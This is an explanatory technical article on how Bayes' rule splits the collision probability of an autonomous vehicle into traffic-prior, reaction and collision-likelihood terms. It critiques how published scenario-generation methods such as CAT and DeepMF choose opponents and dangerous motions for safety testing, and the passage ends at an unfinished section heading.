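# Bayesian estimates of collision probability and the search for dangerous test cases for autonomous vehicles

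## Why dangerous test cases must be searched for

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software instead of a person. Its developers need to know how often it will crash and in what circumstances, preferably before it carries passengers. One family of methods starts from a snapshot of traffic, which consists of a map of the road and the positions and speeds of everyone on it over the last second or so. From the snapshot, a computer estimates how likely the car is to hit something in the next few seconds, and which other vehicle, making which move, would probably be involved. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, splits the estimate into parts that existing software can compute. Testers then use the estimates to find or build the traffic situations in which the car is most likely to fail.

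The *tested car* is the vehicle under evaluation, which research papers usually call the ego vehicle or the AV. The *opponent* is the nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian that testers single out as the likely cause of a collision. The snapshot is called the *current state*. The *horizon* is the number of seconds ahead within which a collision counts, often eight. The *collision probability* is the chance, given the current state, that the tested car collides within the horizon.

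### How rare crashes are

Engineers usually cannot prove by logic alone that driving software is safe. Much of it learns from data and is a black box to outsiders, as Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) note in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. So engineers have to test it, and the most direct test is to put the car in ordinary traffic and count the crashes.

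The problem is that there are so few crashes to count. Average US drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles, according to a figure cited in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The robotaxi company Waymo gives the same rate for 2022, based on national counts of police-reported crashes. It adds that those 5.9 million crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The 3.3 figure is the fair comparison for a fleet that counts only its own vehicles.

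In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles are needed to demonstrate such rates. If a car has probability F of a failure in any one mile, it drives n miles without a failure with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, the tester needs n large enough that a car with rate F would have only a 5 percent chance of driving n miles without a failure. That gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), or roughly 3/F. US traffic kills 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so showing that a car's death rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

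A real fleet will have some failures, and the tester will then want to estimate their rate. With x failures, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20 percent therefore takes 96 failures of whatever kind is being measured, and the fleet has to drive until it has had that many. The table gives the results at 95 percent confidence. Its last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

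| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

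Later papers often shorten this to "hundreds of millions of miles". That figure is about right for injuries but far too low for deaths, while crashes of any severity need only tens of millions.

Fleets have since driven that far. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 in the company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million of those miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Road mileage is therefore now sufficient to show that a robotaxi service injures people less often than human drivers do, although Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

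However, Waymo gathered this evidence after putting the cars into service, and the total pools many software releases, but a developer has to judge the next release before it goes out. Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a change to the car may require a whole new round of testing.

Simulated miles are cheaper, and Waymo had already driven 15 billion of them by the same paper's count. But in a simulation that faithfully copies ordinary traffic, a car will crash just as rarely as it does in ordinary traffic. For the dense reinforcement learning paper, Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million simulated highway drives of 400 metres each, in which the surrounding vehicles behaved as vehicles do in recorded data. The tested car crashed at a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive, or about 37 times in total, so nearly all the computing went into drives without a crash.

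Testers cannot try every driving scenario. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, describes the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite. Simulator time is better spent where a crash is likely, so testers need some way of recognising such scenarios in advance. The review calls a scenario critical if it carries a potential risk of harm that engineers need to look into, and these critical scenarios are the dangerous test cases that a search tries to find.

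### Logs, simulators and planners

Searches often start from real traffic. Cars with sensors record their surroundings as they drive, and software turns the recordings into *logs*, which list where each road user was at each moment. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public collection of logs, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It holds 574 hours of driving from six US cities, in more than 100,000 segments of 20 seconds. The logs give each road user's position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second. The dataset also includes maps of lanes, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs, and the state of the traffic lights.

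For forecasting, the segments are divided into shorter scenes of about nine seconds. A program receives one second of history and must predict the next eight. Newer forecasting models such as *RetroMotion* (2025) still use this split. The current state is filled from the second of history and the map, and the split is why eight seconds is such a common horizon.

Ettinger and colleagues selected these scenes by searching a far larger body of data for merges, lane changes, turns across oncoming traffic, close approaches and hard accelerations, because most vehicles in typical recordings go straight ahead at a constant speed. The logs can still contain very few crashes. At 25 miles an hour, 574 hours of driving covers about 14,000 miles, over which US drivers would have 0.03 crashes on average. Selecting for close encounters may raise that number, but hardly enough to supply a tester with cases.

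A simulator can produce the missing crashes. It loads a scene, moves every vehicle forward in small time steps and records any contact. Some simulators, such as CARLA, also render realistic camera images, while others, such as MetaDrive, are lightweight. In both kinds, the surrounding vehicles can follow their recorded paths, or the tester can give one of them a more dangerous path.

The software that drives the tested car in the simulation is called the *planner*. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which alters recorded traffic to provoke crashes, used three kinds. A replay planner moves the car along its recorded path, whatever the other road users do. The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula from traffic research that sets the car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The car accelerates towards a preferred speed on an open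 road and brakes when the gap gets too short. A learned policy is a neural network trained to drive by trial and error, typically with a reward for progress towards the destination and a penalty for collisions.

Zhang and colleagues first ran all three planners on 100 logged scenes without changing the traffic. The replay planner crashed in none of them, the Intelligent Driver Model in 34 percent and the learned policy in 14 percent. These numbers are not crash rates for the road, where human drivers cover about half a million miles per reported crash, because the scenes come from a collection of difficult moments. The surrounding vehicles also follow their recorded paths even when the tested car is no longer where the recorded car was, so some of the collisions probably happened because the traffic could not react. The replay planner's zero is no more informative, because the planner repeats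 a drive that ended safely and can crash only if the surrounding traffic changes.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible cause, given that a result has happened. That probability is how common the cause is multiplied by how often it produces the result, divided by the sum of these products over all possible causes.

Suppose a shop stocks 900 light bulbs from one factory and 100 from another. One percent of the first factory's bulbs and 20 percent of the second's are faulty, so the shop has 9 faulty bulbs from the first factory and 20 from the second. If a customer returns a faulty bulb, the chance that it came from the second factory is 20 out of 29, or about 69 percent, even though that factory supplied only a tenth of the shop's bulbs.

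Statisticians call the second factory's initial 10 percent its *prior* probability and the 69 percent its *posterior* probability. The sum in the division, 29 faulty bulbs in 1,000, gives the chance that a bulb from the shelf is faulty, 2.9 percent. In traffic, the causes are the motions that other vehicles might make, and the result is a collision. The posterior shows which motions are most likely to have caused a collision, and the sum is the collision probability. A sudden swerve is like the second factory, because drivers seldom make one but it may still account for much of the danger.

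### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

A tester may want an example of the car failing or an estimate of how often it fails. People easily confuse these goals because the same simulator and search can serve both.

Specialists call the first goal falsification. Stanford AI Lab describes it as finding any sequence of disturbances, such as another driver's sudden lane change, that leads to a failure. A stricter version is to find the most likely such sequence. One simulated crash is enough for success and gives engineers something concrete to repair, but they still do not know how often to expect that crash. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches also tend to converge on a single failure, perhaps the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

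To measure the probability of a collision, rather than just find a dangerous test case, the tester needs a model of how probable each sequence of disturbances is on real roads. The model can be based on recorded driving or expert judgment. The tester also has to account for all the sequences that end in failure.

Besides their 234 million ordinary drives, which produced 37 crashes, Feng and colleagues ran 3.15 million in which a program trained with dense reinforcement learning made the surrounding vehicles perform hostile moves at selected moments. The tested car crashed in 0.321 percent of these drives, roughly 10,000 times in all. This provides many more failures to study, but the crash rate is about 20,000 times higher than in ordinary traffic. To estimate the ordinary rate, the researchers used importance sampling, weighting each crash by how probable its sequence of moves is in ordinary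 traffic relative to the hostile version. The weighted rate agreed with the ordinary one to within the precision of the experiment.

### From a traffic snapshot to a crash rate

A tester who starts with a snapshot and wants both kinds of answer has seven things to do, in this order:

1. Write down the collision probability for the current state and use Bayes' rule to split it into factors that software can estimate.
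2. Choose the hazardous vehicle. Nearly half of the scenes in the Waymo dataset contain more than 32 road users, and most of them will have little chance of touching the tested car within eight seconds.
3. Predict the motions: what the opponent may do, with a probability for each possibility, and how the tested car will react.
4. Test each pair of predicted motions for contact.
5. Search, with the resulting score as a guide to which scenes to run in the simulator and which motion to give the opponent.
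6. Weight each collision by how often its circumstances arise on real roads. Someone who only wants examples of failure can leave this out.
7. Check the scores against the collisions that actually occur, because a score can put scenes in the right order of danger and still be far off as a probability.

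## Writing the collision probability with Bayes' rule

In an invented example, the tested car is driving with car A beside it in the next lane and car B ahead of it in its own lane. Five futures are possible over the next eight seconds: A cuts in hard in front of the tested car, A cuts in gently, B brakes hard, B brakes moderately, or both A and B drive normally.

| Future | Probability | Chance of a crash if it occurs | Product | Share of all crashes |
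|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cuts in hard | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.00100 | 48% |
| A cuts in gently | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.00050 | 24% |
| B brakes hard | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.00050 | 24% |
| B brakes moderately | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.00009 | 4% |
| Both drive normally | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00209 | 100% |

Each product is the probability of a future times the chance of a crash in that future. As with the light bulbs, the products add up to the total probability, which here is a collision probability of 0.00209, or about one crash in 480 such situations. Dividing each product by this total gives the posterior, in the last column. Hard cut-ins are as rare as hard braking, but they cause twice as many crashes because the tested car is twice as likely to crash in them.

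### The derivation

Let X be the current state and C the event that the tested car collides within the horizon. Let o be a motion of the opponent, meaning its position and heading at every moment up to the horizon, and let r be a motion of the tested car over the same period. The vertical bar in the formulas means "given".

If a crash happens, it happens together with some particular pair of motions, so the collision probability is a sum over all pairs:

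P(C | X) = Σₒ Σᵣ P(o, r, C | X)

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the one. Applied to the pair of motions and the collision, this rule gives:

P(o, r, C | X) = P(o, r | X) · P(C | o, r, X)

It also splits the pair of motions:

P(o, r | X) = P(o | X) · P(r | o, X)

Substituting both lines into the sum gives the full formula:

P(C | X) = Σₒ P(o | X) Σᵣ P(r | o, X) · P(C | o, r, X)

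P(o | X) is the traffic prior, which comes from a motion-prediction model. P(r | o, X) is the reaction model. P(C | o, r, X) is the collision likelihood, the chance that motions o and r end in contact. The inner sum, over the tested car's motions, gives the values in the "chance of a crash" column of the table. For A's hard cut-in, suppose the tested car brakes in time with probability 0.8 and too late with probability 0.2, and only late braking ends in contact. Then the inner sum is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

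Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) follow the same steps in equations 1 to 4 of their paper on *DeepMF*, a method for simulating dangerous traffic. They start from the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if a collision happens and 0 if not, which is the collision probability. They use integrals where the formulas above have sums, because real motions vary continuously. Software uses sums because it works with a limited set of candidate motions.

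Dividing one term by the total gives the posterior for that pair of motions:

P(o, r | C, X) = P(o | X) · P(r | o, X) · P(C | o, r, X) / P(C | X)

This is Proposition 2 of CAT, in which Zhang and colleagues write "proportional to" and leave out the denominator. The denominator is the same for every pair of motions in a scene, so omitting it doesn't change which pair ranks highest. CAT also drops X from the collision likelihood, on the grounds that contact depends only on the two motions. This is valid as long as the description of a motion includes the size of the vehicle.

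### Adding the opponent's identity

The formula so far takes the opponent as given. Zhang and colleagues take it from a label in the Waymo dataset, and Li and colleagues train a separate network to pick it. Li and colleagues list the choice of a hazardous road user as one of the four parts of their factorisation, but none of their equations contains a term for it. The term is easy to add. With i for the identity of the opponent:

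P(C | X) = Σᵢ P(i | X) Σₒ P(o | i, X) Σᵣ P(r | i, o, X) · P(C | i, o, r, X)

In the example, i is the car that departs from normal driving: A with probability 0.03, B with probability 0.05, and neither with probability 0.92. If A departs, it cuts in hard one time in six. The posterior for A is the sum of its two rows, 72 percent. So B departs more often, but A causes most of the crashes, and a tester who wants collisions should pick A. P(i | X) therefore needs care. The scores from DeepMF's network cannot be used as P(i | X), because the network learns from recorded vehicles that came close to the recorded car or shared its path, which does not measure how often a driver departs from normal driving.

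The sum over i is valid only if exactly one value of i applies to each future. If i runs through everyone nearby, the sum counts twice any future in which two vehicles are both on course to hit the tested car. The collision probability then lies between the largest of the single-opponent probabilities and their sum. For A and B these limits are 0.0015 and 0.00209. In this example the collision probability equals the upper limit because the two cars never depart together.

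"To blame" here means only that A's motion led to the crash. Whether the tested car should have avoided the crash is a separate question. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) hold the tested car responsible for a collision only if a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided it in the same encounter. Of the collisions they generated from one set of urban driving logs, 88.7 percent met this test under their main driver model, and 79.7 and 97.1 percent did under two alternative models. Responsibility therefore depends on the choice of driver model, which is not part of Bayes' rule.

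### The total, the posterior and the top-scoring motion

The example yields a collision probability of 0.00209, a posterior distribution over four motions, and a highest-scoring motion, A's hard cut-in, which scores 0.001. Papers on test generation often switch between these three results without noting the change.

DeepMF is a clear case. Li and colleagues state that they want to maximise the expected value of a collision given X, and they then write this goal as their equation 5:

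maxₒ P(o | X) Σᵣ P(r | o, X) · P(C | o, r, X)

Equation 5 replaces the sum over the opponent's motions with a maximum. But once X is fixed, the expected value of a collision is a single number, so there is nothing to maximise. Equation 5 actually gives the collision probability multiplied by the largest share in the posterior, which in the example is 0.00209 × 48 percent ≈ 0.001.

This quantity is sensible for choosing an attack. The motion with the highest value is the most probable explanation of a crash, and the traffic prior keeps the tester from choosing something absurd. Suppose A could also swerve at full lock, with probability 0.00001 and a crash chance of 0.9. The swerve would rank above the hard cut-in by crash chance alone, but with the prior included it scores only 0.000009, so the tester would not choose it.

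The maximum can be a misleading measure of how dangerous a scene is. Suppose a second scene has only one possible unusual motion, with probability 0.006 and a crash chance of 0.2. Its maximum is 0.0012, higher than the first scene's 0.001, although its collision probability is only a little over half as large. The maximum also depends on how finely the prediction model divides up the future. If the model splits A's hard cut-in into ten slightly different paths, each with probability 0.0005, each path scores 0.0001. B's hard braking and A's gentle cut-in, at 0.0005 each, now score higher than any of those paths, although the traffic is the same and the total collision probability is still 0.00209.

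DeepMF's pseudocode and text also differ on how to choose the opponent's motion. The pseudocode adds up the reactions for each motion, as equation 5 requires, while the rule in the text is to take the motion from the single highest-scoring pair that collides. These rules can select different motions. Suppose the 0.2 crash chance of the hard cut-in comes from four different late reactions, each with probability 0.05, while B's hard braking leads to a crash through one reaction with probability 0.1. The best pair for A then scores 0.00025 and the best pair for B 0.0005, so the pair rule selects B and the summing rule selects A. If no pair collides, the program described in the text takes the highest-scoring pair anyway, so it returns a motion even for a scene whose estimated collision probability is zero.

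The test platform in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) scores a path by multiplying its plausibility by its collision likelihood and by a measure of how smooth the motion is. Smoothness can enter Bayes' rule only as a correction to the traffic prior, which would then have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The product is a risk score that can rank paths, but its sum over all paths is not a collision probability.

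### Does the opponent react to the tested car?

In proving Proposition 2, Zhang and colleagues assume that the tested car's motion depends on the opponent's motion and not the reverse. The derivation above does not need this assumption, because P(o, r) = P(o) · P(r | o) = P(r) · P(o | r) for any two quantities, however they influence each other.

Testers take the traffic prior from a model trained on records of human driving and the reaction from the software under test. Multiplying the two is therefore correct only if the opponent would have moved the same way next to a different car.

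Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 recorded merges. In 90 of them, the driver on the main road slows down to leave a gap, and the merging car takes it safely. In the other 910 there is no gap, but ten merging drivers force their way in and two of them crash. Cut-ins thus happen in 100 of the 1,000 merges, and 2 percent of them end in a crash. The formula gives a collision probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which matches the two crashes in 1,000 merges.

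If a tester makes a simulated car cut in every time, whatever the car on the main road does, there is no gap in 91 percent of the merges. One in five cut-ins without a gap ends in a crash, so the chance of a crash is 18 percent. A model trained on the records would predict 2 percent, because the recorded drivers mostly cut in when somebody had made room. The tester could also make the opposite mistake and multiply the simulator's 18 percent by the recorded frequency of cut-ins, which gives 0.018, nine times the true collision probability.

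Statisticians distinguish the probability of an outcome after *seeing* an action from its probability after *forcing* the action. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) measured the difference in a simple simulation. A robot car and a human-driven car approached the same crossing point from 15 metres away, at 5 and 8 metres per second. The human driver followed the Intelligent Driver Model with some randomness, and the robot car accelerated hard to get through first. The researchers predicted the human's motion by conditioning on the robot car's whole planned path, and compared this with 10,000 simulated runs in which the robot car drove that path. In the prediction, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. In the simulated runs, the human sometimes did not yield, and began braking much later even when yielding. The results differed because conditioning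 on the complete path amounts to telling the human driver about it in advance.

In a collision estimate the roles are reversed, since the tester conditions on the opponent's path and predicts the tested car's motion. With the same bias, the tested car would be predicted to brake for a cut-in before the cut-in starts, and the estimated collision probability would be too low.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which observing an action and forcing it give the same answer. The model must have the full state as input, and no unobserved factor may drive both the action and the outcome. This is plausible over a tenth of a second, because neither driver can yet have responded to what the other is doing in that instant, but not over eight seconds, because the later part of the opponent's path contains responses to the tested car. It is therefore safer to move both vehicles forward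 in small steps, each responding to everything that has happened so far, which makes the one-way condition unnecessary. The data still have to cover the move in question. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that accepting an action as input is not enough for a model to identify how other road users would respond to an intervention that nobody chose.

CAT and DeepMF always make the tested car the one that reacts. *M2I* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier prediction model with the same factorisation, is more flexible because it trains a classifier to decide which vehicle in a pair is the "influencer" and which is the "reactor". The training labels come from the recorded paths, and the reactor is the vehicle that reaches the paths' closest point later. If the tested car reaches a crossing first and the opponent gives way, M2I would make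 the opponent the reactor, while CAT would still make it the tested car. M2I also uses an "approximately equal" sign for the product of the two models. This is more accurate than an equals sign because the equality holds for the true probabilities, but the separately trained models introduce error.

In a scripted attack, the condition always holds because the simulator makes the opponent follow its chosen path whatever the tested car does. The crash probability should therefore be the one that applies when the opponent is forced onto that path. The resulting score is useful for choosing attacks, but it doesn't estimate how often the crash would happen on a road where other drivers respond to the tested car.

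### One opponent at a time

Zhang and colleagues justify using a single attacker per scene by noting that most accidents have two participants. But other vehicles can contribute to a collision without touching anyone, for instance by blocking the lane the tested car would have swerved into. *KG-ASG* (2026) includes such vehicles in its attacks. One vehicle may cause the collision, while "support" vehicles only affect the danger around the tested car and must not hit it. In the formula, the support vehicles belong in the reaction model, so a reaction model that includes only the opponent will overestimate the tested car's chances of escape.

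The example also assumes that A and B never depart from normal driving at the same time. If their departures were independent, both would depart in 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 of cases, which is nearly as large as the whole collision probability. These double departures would add about 4 percent to the total if 5 percent of them ended in a crash, but more than a third if 50 percent did. The simplification is acceptable when two departures together are not much more dangerous than either alone. It is weakest when departures have a common cause, such as an obstacle that makes several drivers brake at once.

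*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends CAT's formula to several attackers. Adding a second attacker raised the share of scenes that ended in a collision from 64 to 90 percent with a replay planner, but only from 45 to 51 percent with a learned policy. The paper's equation multiplies the attackers' collision likelihoods, which would give the probability that they all hit the tested car. With likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.1, that is 0.02, whereas the probability that at least one hits is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Taken literally, the equation gives a score of zero to an attack in which one car is certain to hit and the other is certain to miss. The paper also assumes that all the vehicles' futures are independent, including the tested car's, so its formula leaves out the tested car's reaction to the attackers.

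Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, first consider one opponent at a time and then correct this approximation. Each vehicle in their simulation can be in 900 states, so a pair has 810,000 joint states and five vehicles have about 6 × 10¹⁴, too many to enumerate. They therefore estimate the failure probability separately for the tested car and each other vehicle. A neural network, trained on simulations of the full scene, then weights these estimates in each state and adds its own estimate for situations that the pairs describe badly.

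The vehicle first chosen as the opponent can also become the wrong choice later in a run. Xiao and colleagues rescore all surrounding vehicles at every simulation step and switch opponents if another vehicle has the highest score for several steps in a row. They had to switch in 12 to 16 percent of their runs.

### A fixed horizon

With an eight-second horizon, a crash after 8.1 seconds adds nothing to the collision probability, even if it was already unavoidable at 7.9 seconds. Lengthening the horizon can raise the probability but never lower it, so comparing two scenes requires the same horizon for both.

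A tester also cannot add up collision probabilities from successive snapshots if their prediction windows overlap, because the same crash may be counted more than once. Some versions of DeepMF replan every one, two or four seconds, and each plan looks ahead afresh. With an eight-second horizon and a new snapshot every second, the same crash can fall within eight windows. The windows have to follow each other without overlap. If p₁ is the collision probability in the first window, and p₂ the probability in the second given that the car got through the first, the probability of a crash in either is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If both probabilities are 0.00209, as in the example, the result is just under 0.00418.

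### Does the least reward mean the likeliest collision?

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to train a driving policy as well as to test one. To make the policy robust, they want to train it in the realistic traffic that gives it the lowest total reward, counted as metres of progress minus a penalty for a collision. In Proposition 1, they equate this with finding the opponent motion with the highest posterior probability given a collision, assuming that the policy always heads for its destination and that a collision ends the run. Roughly, they argue that a collision cuts off further reward and adds a penalty, so the worst traffic must cause a collision, and the worst realistic traffic is therefore the most probable motion that causes one.

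This argument has two gaps. First, the traffic that minimises reward may not cause a collision. On a 100-metre route with a collision penalty of 10, a car that crashes after 80 metres earns 70, while a car that gets stuck behind a stopped truck after 5 metres earns only 5. Assuming that the policy always makes progress rules this case out, as does setting the penalty higher than the length of the route. Second, even with one of these fixes, the least reward comes from the earliest crash, however improbable, while the posterior favours the most probable crash, regardless of when it happens. The proof replaces "any realistic motion" with "the most probable motion", which is a reasonable change of objective but means that the two problems are not equivalent.

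*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) offers a cleaner link. Its attacker, in a method called ADV-0, seeks low reward for the tested car subject to a limit on how far the attacker's choice of motions may stray from the traffic prior. The solution has the shape of Bayes' rule:

P*(o | X) = P(o | X) · exp(−J(o)/T) / Z

Here J(o) is the expected total reward of the tested car against motion o, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature T sets how strongly the attacker favours motions that give the car a low reward. The exponential replaces the collision likelihood. The paper's reason is that a driving policy also has to stay on the road and make progress, and an attacker that searches only for collisions never finds the traffic that pushes the car off the road.

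Suppose the futures in the example differ in reward only through the collision penalty. If the penalty is 10 times the temperature, the harmless future keeps 88 percent of the weight and A's hard cut-in gets under 4 percent. If it is 100 times the temperature, the hard cut-in gets more than 99.9 percent. No ratio of penalty to temperature reproduces the shares of 48, 24, 24 and 4 percent, because ADV-0 averages the reward over the tested car's reactions before it takes the exponential. If one took the exponential for each run and then averaged, the weights would approach the collision posterior as the penalty grew. So the link that Proposition 1 claims exists only as a limiting case in which nothing except collisions matters.

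### The same idea for whole runs

A tester with a simulator can apply Bayes' rule to complete runs. Let τ be the record of a run: every state of the scene and every disturbance, or random event, along the way. The failure distribution is the distribution of runs given that they end in failure, which for a car usually means a collision. Corso and colleagues define it as

f(τ) = p(τ) · 1[τ ends in failure] / P(failure)

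where p(τ) is the ordinary probability of the run and the bracketed term is 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all failed runs and is therefore the total probability of failure. This is the posterior again, with simpler ingredients. A finished run either contains a collision or does not, so the collision likelihood is always 0 or 1. There is no separate reaction model, because the simulator runs the actual planner. All vehicles can respond to each other at every step, and the definition needs neither a single opponent nor one-way influence. It does depend on p(τ), and so on how well the simulated disturbances match real traffic. For want of driving data, Corso and colleagues set theirs by hand: in each step of 0.18 seconds, another vehicle has a probability of 0.976 of behaving normally and 0.001 of slowing down sharply.

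Papers differ on when a run ends. Corso and colleagues end it when it reaches a terminal state, such as a collision. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* uses runs with a fixed number of steps, which corresponds to the horizon in the snapshot formula. It also lets the tester define failure by choosing any measurement of the run and a threshold, so a failure need not be a collision.

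Corso and colleagues also show how to draw runs from this distribution one step at a time. Let v(s) be the probability of eventual failure from state s. It is 1 in a failure state, 0 in a safe final state, and otherwise the average of v over the possible next states, weighted by how probable the disturbances leading to them are. They then choose each disturbance x with probability

p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

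where s′ is the state to which x leads. This is Bayes' rule for a single step, with v(s) as the total. When one multiplies these probabilities along a whole run, each v in the middle appears once above the line and once below it and cancels. What remains is the ordinary probability of the disturbances divided by v at the start, which is f(τ). In the example, v at the start is 0.00209 and the procedure selects A's hard cut-in with probability 0.005 × 0.2 / 0.00209, or 48 percent. The difficulty lies in computing v, since anyone who knows it at the start already knows the collision probability.

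A search for the single most probable failure would return A's hard cut-in every time and never B, which is involved in 28 percent of crashes. Sampling can also miss failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) gives the example of a bell curve centred on zero, where a value counts as a failure if it is above 5 or below −5. The two groups of failures are equally probable, but a sampler that moves in small steps from one failure to the next may never cross the safe region between them, and would then find only one group. Delecki and colleagues therefore run many samplers from different starting points.

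## Choosing the hazardous vehicle

The table of five futures shows that A is the opponent to choose, but testers have no such table for a real scene. Building one would require predicting the motions of every nearby vehicle and the tested car's reaction to each of them. Testers therefore usually choose an opponent first and run these computationally demanding predictions only for that vehicle. Researchers have chosen the opponent using labels in the recorded data, a trained network, a rough estimate of crash probability, or hand-written rules.

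### Labels in the recorded data

For CAT, Zhang and colleagues took 500 Waymo scenes in which the dataset labels one road user as an "object of interest" in relation to the recorded car, and made that vehicle the opponent. Using the label requires no computation, and a tester can compare several attack methods with the same opponent.

However, the label is attached to the recording, so traffic that a simulator has just produced has no labels. This is one reason Li and colleagues replaced them in DeepMF. The label also stays the same when the planner changes. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, it may never meet the marked vehicle, and another vehicle may have become the main danger.

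### A score learned from recordings

DeepMF trains a network to score every surrounding vehicle, using labels that a program makes from the recordings. A vehicle is a positive example if its recorded path overlaps the recorded car's path, as when one follows the other along a road. It is also positive if the centres of the two vehicles ever come closer than the length of the recorded car, as when they drive side by side. All other vehicles are negative examples. The network receives the scene both as lines and points and as an image. Making the labels requires the whole recording, but the trained network needs only the map and a short history of each vehicle's motion.

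Most vehicles in a scene are negative, and many are easy to recognise as such. With an ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the small penalties from all these easy cases can outweigh the penalties from the few positives. Li and colleagues therefore use focal loss:

loss = −α (1 − p)^γ log p

The weight α balances the two classes, and γ sets how strongly training concentrates on hard cases. With γ = 2, a common setting, the extra factor cuts the penalty for an easy vehicle with p = 0.9 to 1 percent, but leaves 81 percent of the penalty for a vehicle that the network gets badly wrong, with p = 0.1.

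With focal loss, the network's output is no longer a probability. If vehicles of a certain kind are positive one time in ten, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.1, but focal loss with γ = 2 and equal class weights is lowest at about 0.31. The ranking of the vehicles stays the same, so this does no harm if the tester only wants the top one.

The labels are a bigger problem because they mark interaction rather than danger. Almost all the recorded drives ended safely, so a positive label usually means only that a vehicle was near the recorded car. A car that followed at a steady distance for nine seconds gets the same label as one that cut in and forced the driver to brake.

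Some dangerous vehicles get a negative label. Suppose the recorded car drives through a green light while a car on the side street stops at the red. Their paths never overlap and their centres stay more than a car's length apart, so the waiting car is a negative example. If the waiting car had run the light, it might have caused the worst crash possible in that scene. A network trained on many such recordings will learn to give low scores to cars approaching a red light.

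Li and colleagues argue that a distant vehicle could not realistically cut through the traffic in between to attack the tested car. This is a good reason to use the score to rule out distant vehicles, but a weaker reason to trust its ranking of the rest. In the example, A drives alongside the tested car and B drives ahead in the same lane. Both would be labelled positive, so the labels are no basis for preferring A.

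DeepMF's results leave it unclear how well the method chooses the hazardous vehicle. When it replanned the attack every second, it caused a collision in 93 percent of scenes with a replay planner and 88 percent with the Intelligent Driver Model. Li and colleagues compared it with five other complete methods, none of them CAT, but did not test a simpler way of choosing the opponent, such as picking the nearest vehicle. The high collision rates show that the chosen vehicles could reach the tested car, but not that they were the most likely to cause a crash on a real road.

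### Top score or random draw

DeepMF's pseudocode and text also differ on how to choose the opponent from the scores. In the text, Li and colleagues choose the vehicle with the highest score. In the pseudocode, they choose one at random using a softmax, so vehicle i has probability exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ is its score.

Suppose the network gives B a score of 0.9, A a score of 0.8, and eight distant vehicles 0.1 each. A softmax gives different results on these scores than on the network's raw outputs, which are the values before the network converts them to the range from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of runs in which each vehicle becomes the opponent, and its last row shows the shares of crashes from the five-future example.

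| Rule | B | A | Eight distant vehicles together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax of the raw outputs | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| Softmax of the 0-to-1 scores | 18% | 16% | 65% |
| Share of crashes caused | 28% | 72% | 0% |

Always choosing the vehicle with the highest score gives the least diversity. B is the opponent in every run of this scene, and because DeepMF also picks a single best motion, a planner without randomness would face nearly the same attack each time. Any variety has to come from using many scenes. A random draw also tests A, but it uses some runs on vehicles that cannot reach the tested car, and most runs if the softmax works on scores between 0 and 1. With either rule, a vehicle's share of runs does not indicate its share of real crashes.

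The pseudocode draws the opponent once, before the simulation starts, and then replans only its motion. Xiao and colleagues found that in longer runs that vehicle can become the wrong choice.

### Exposure times challenge

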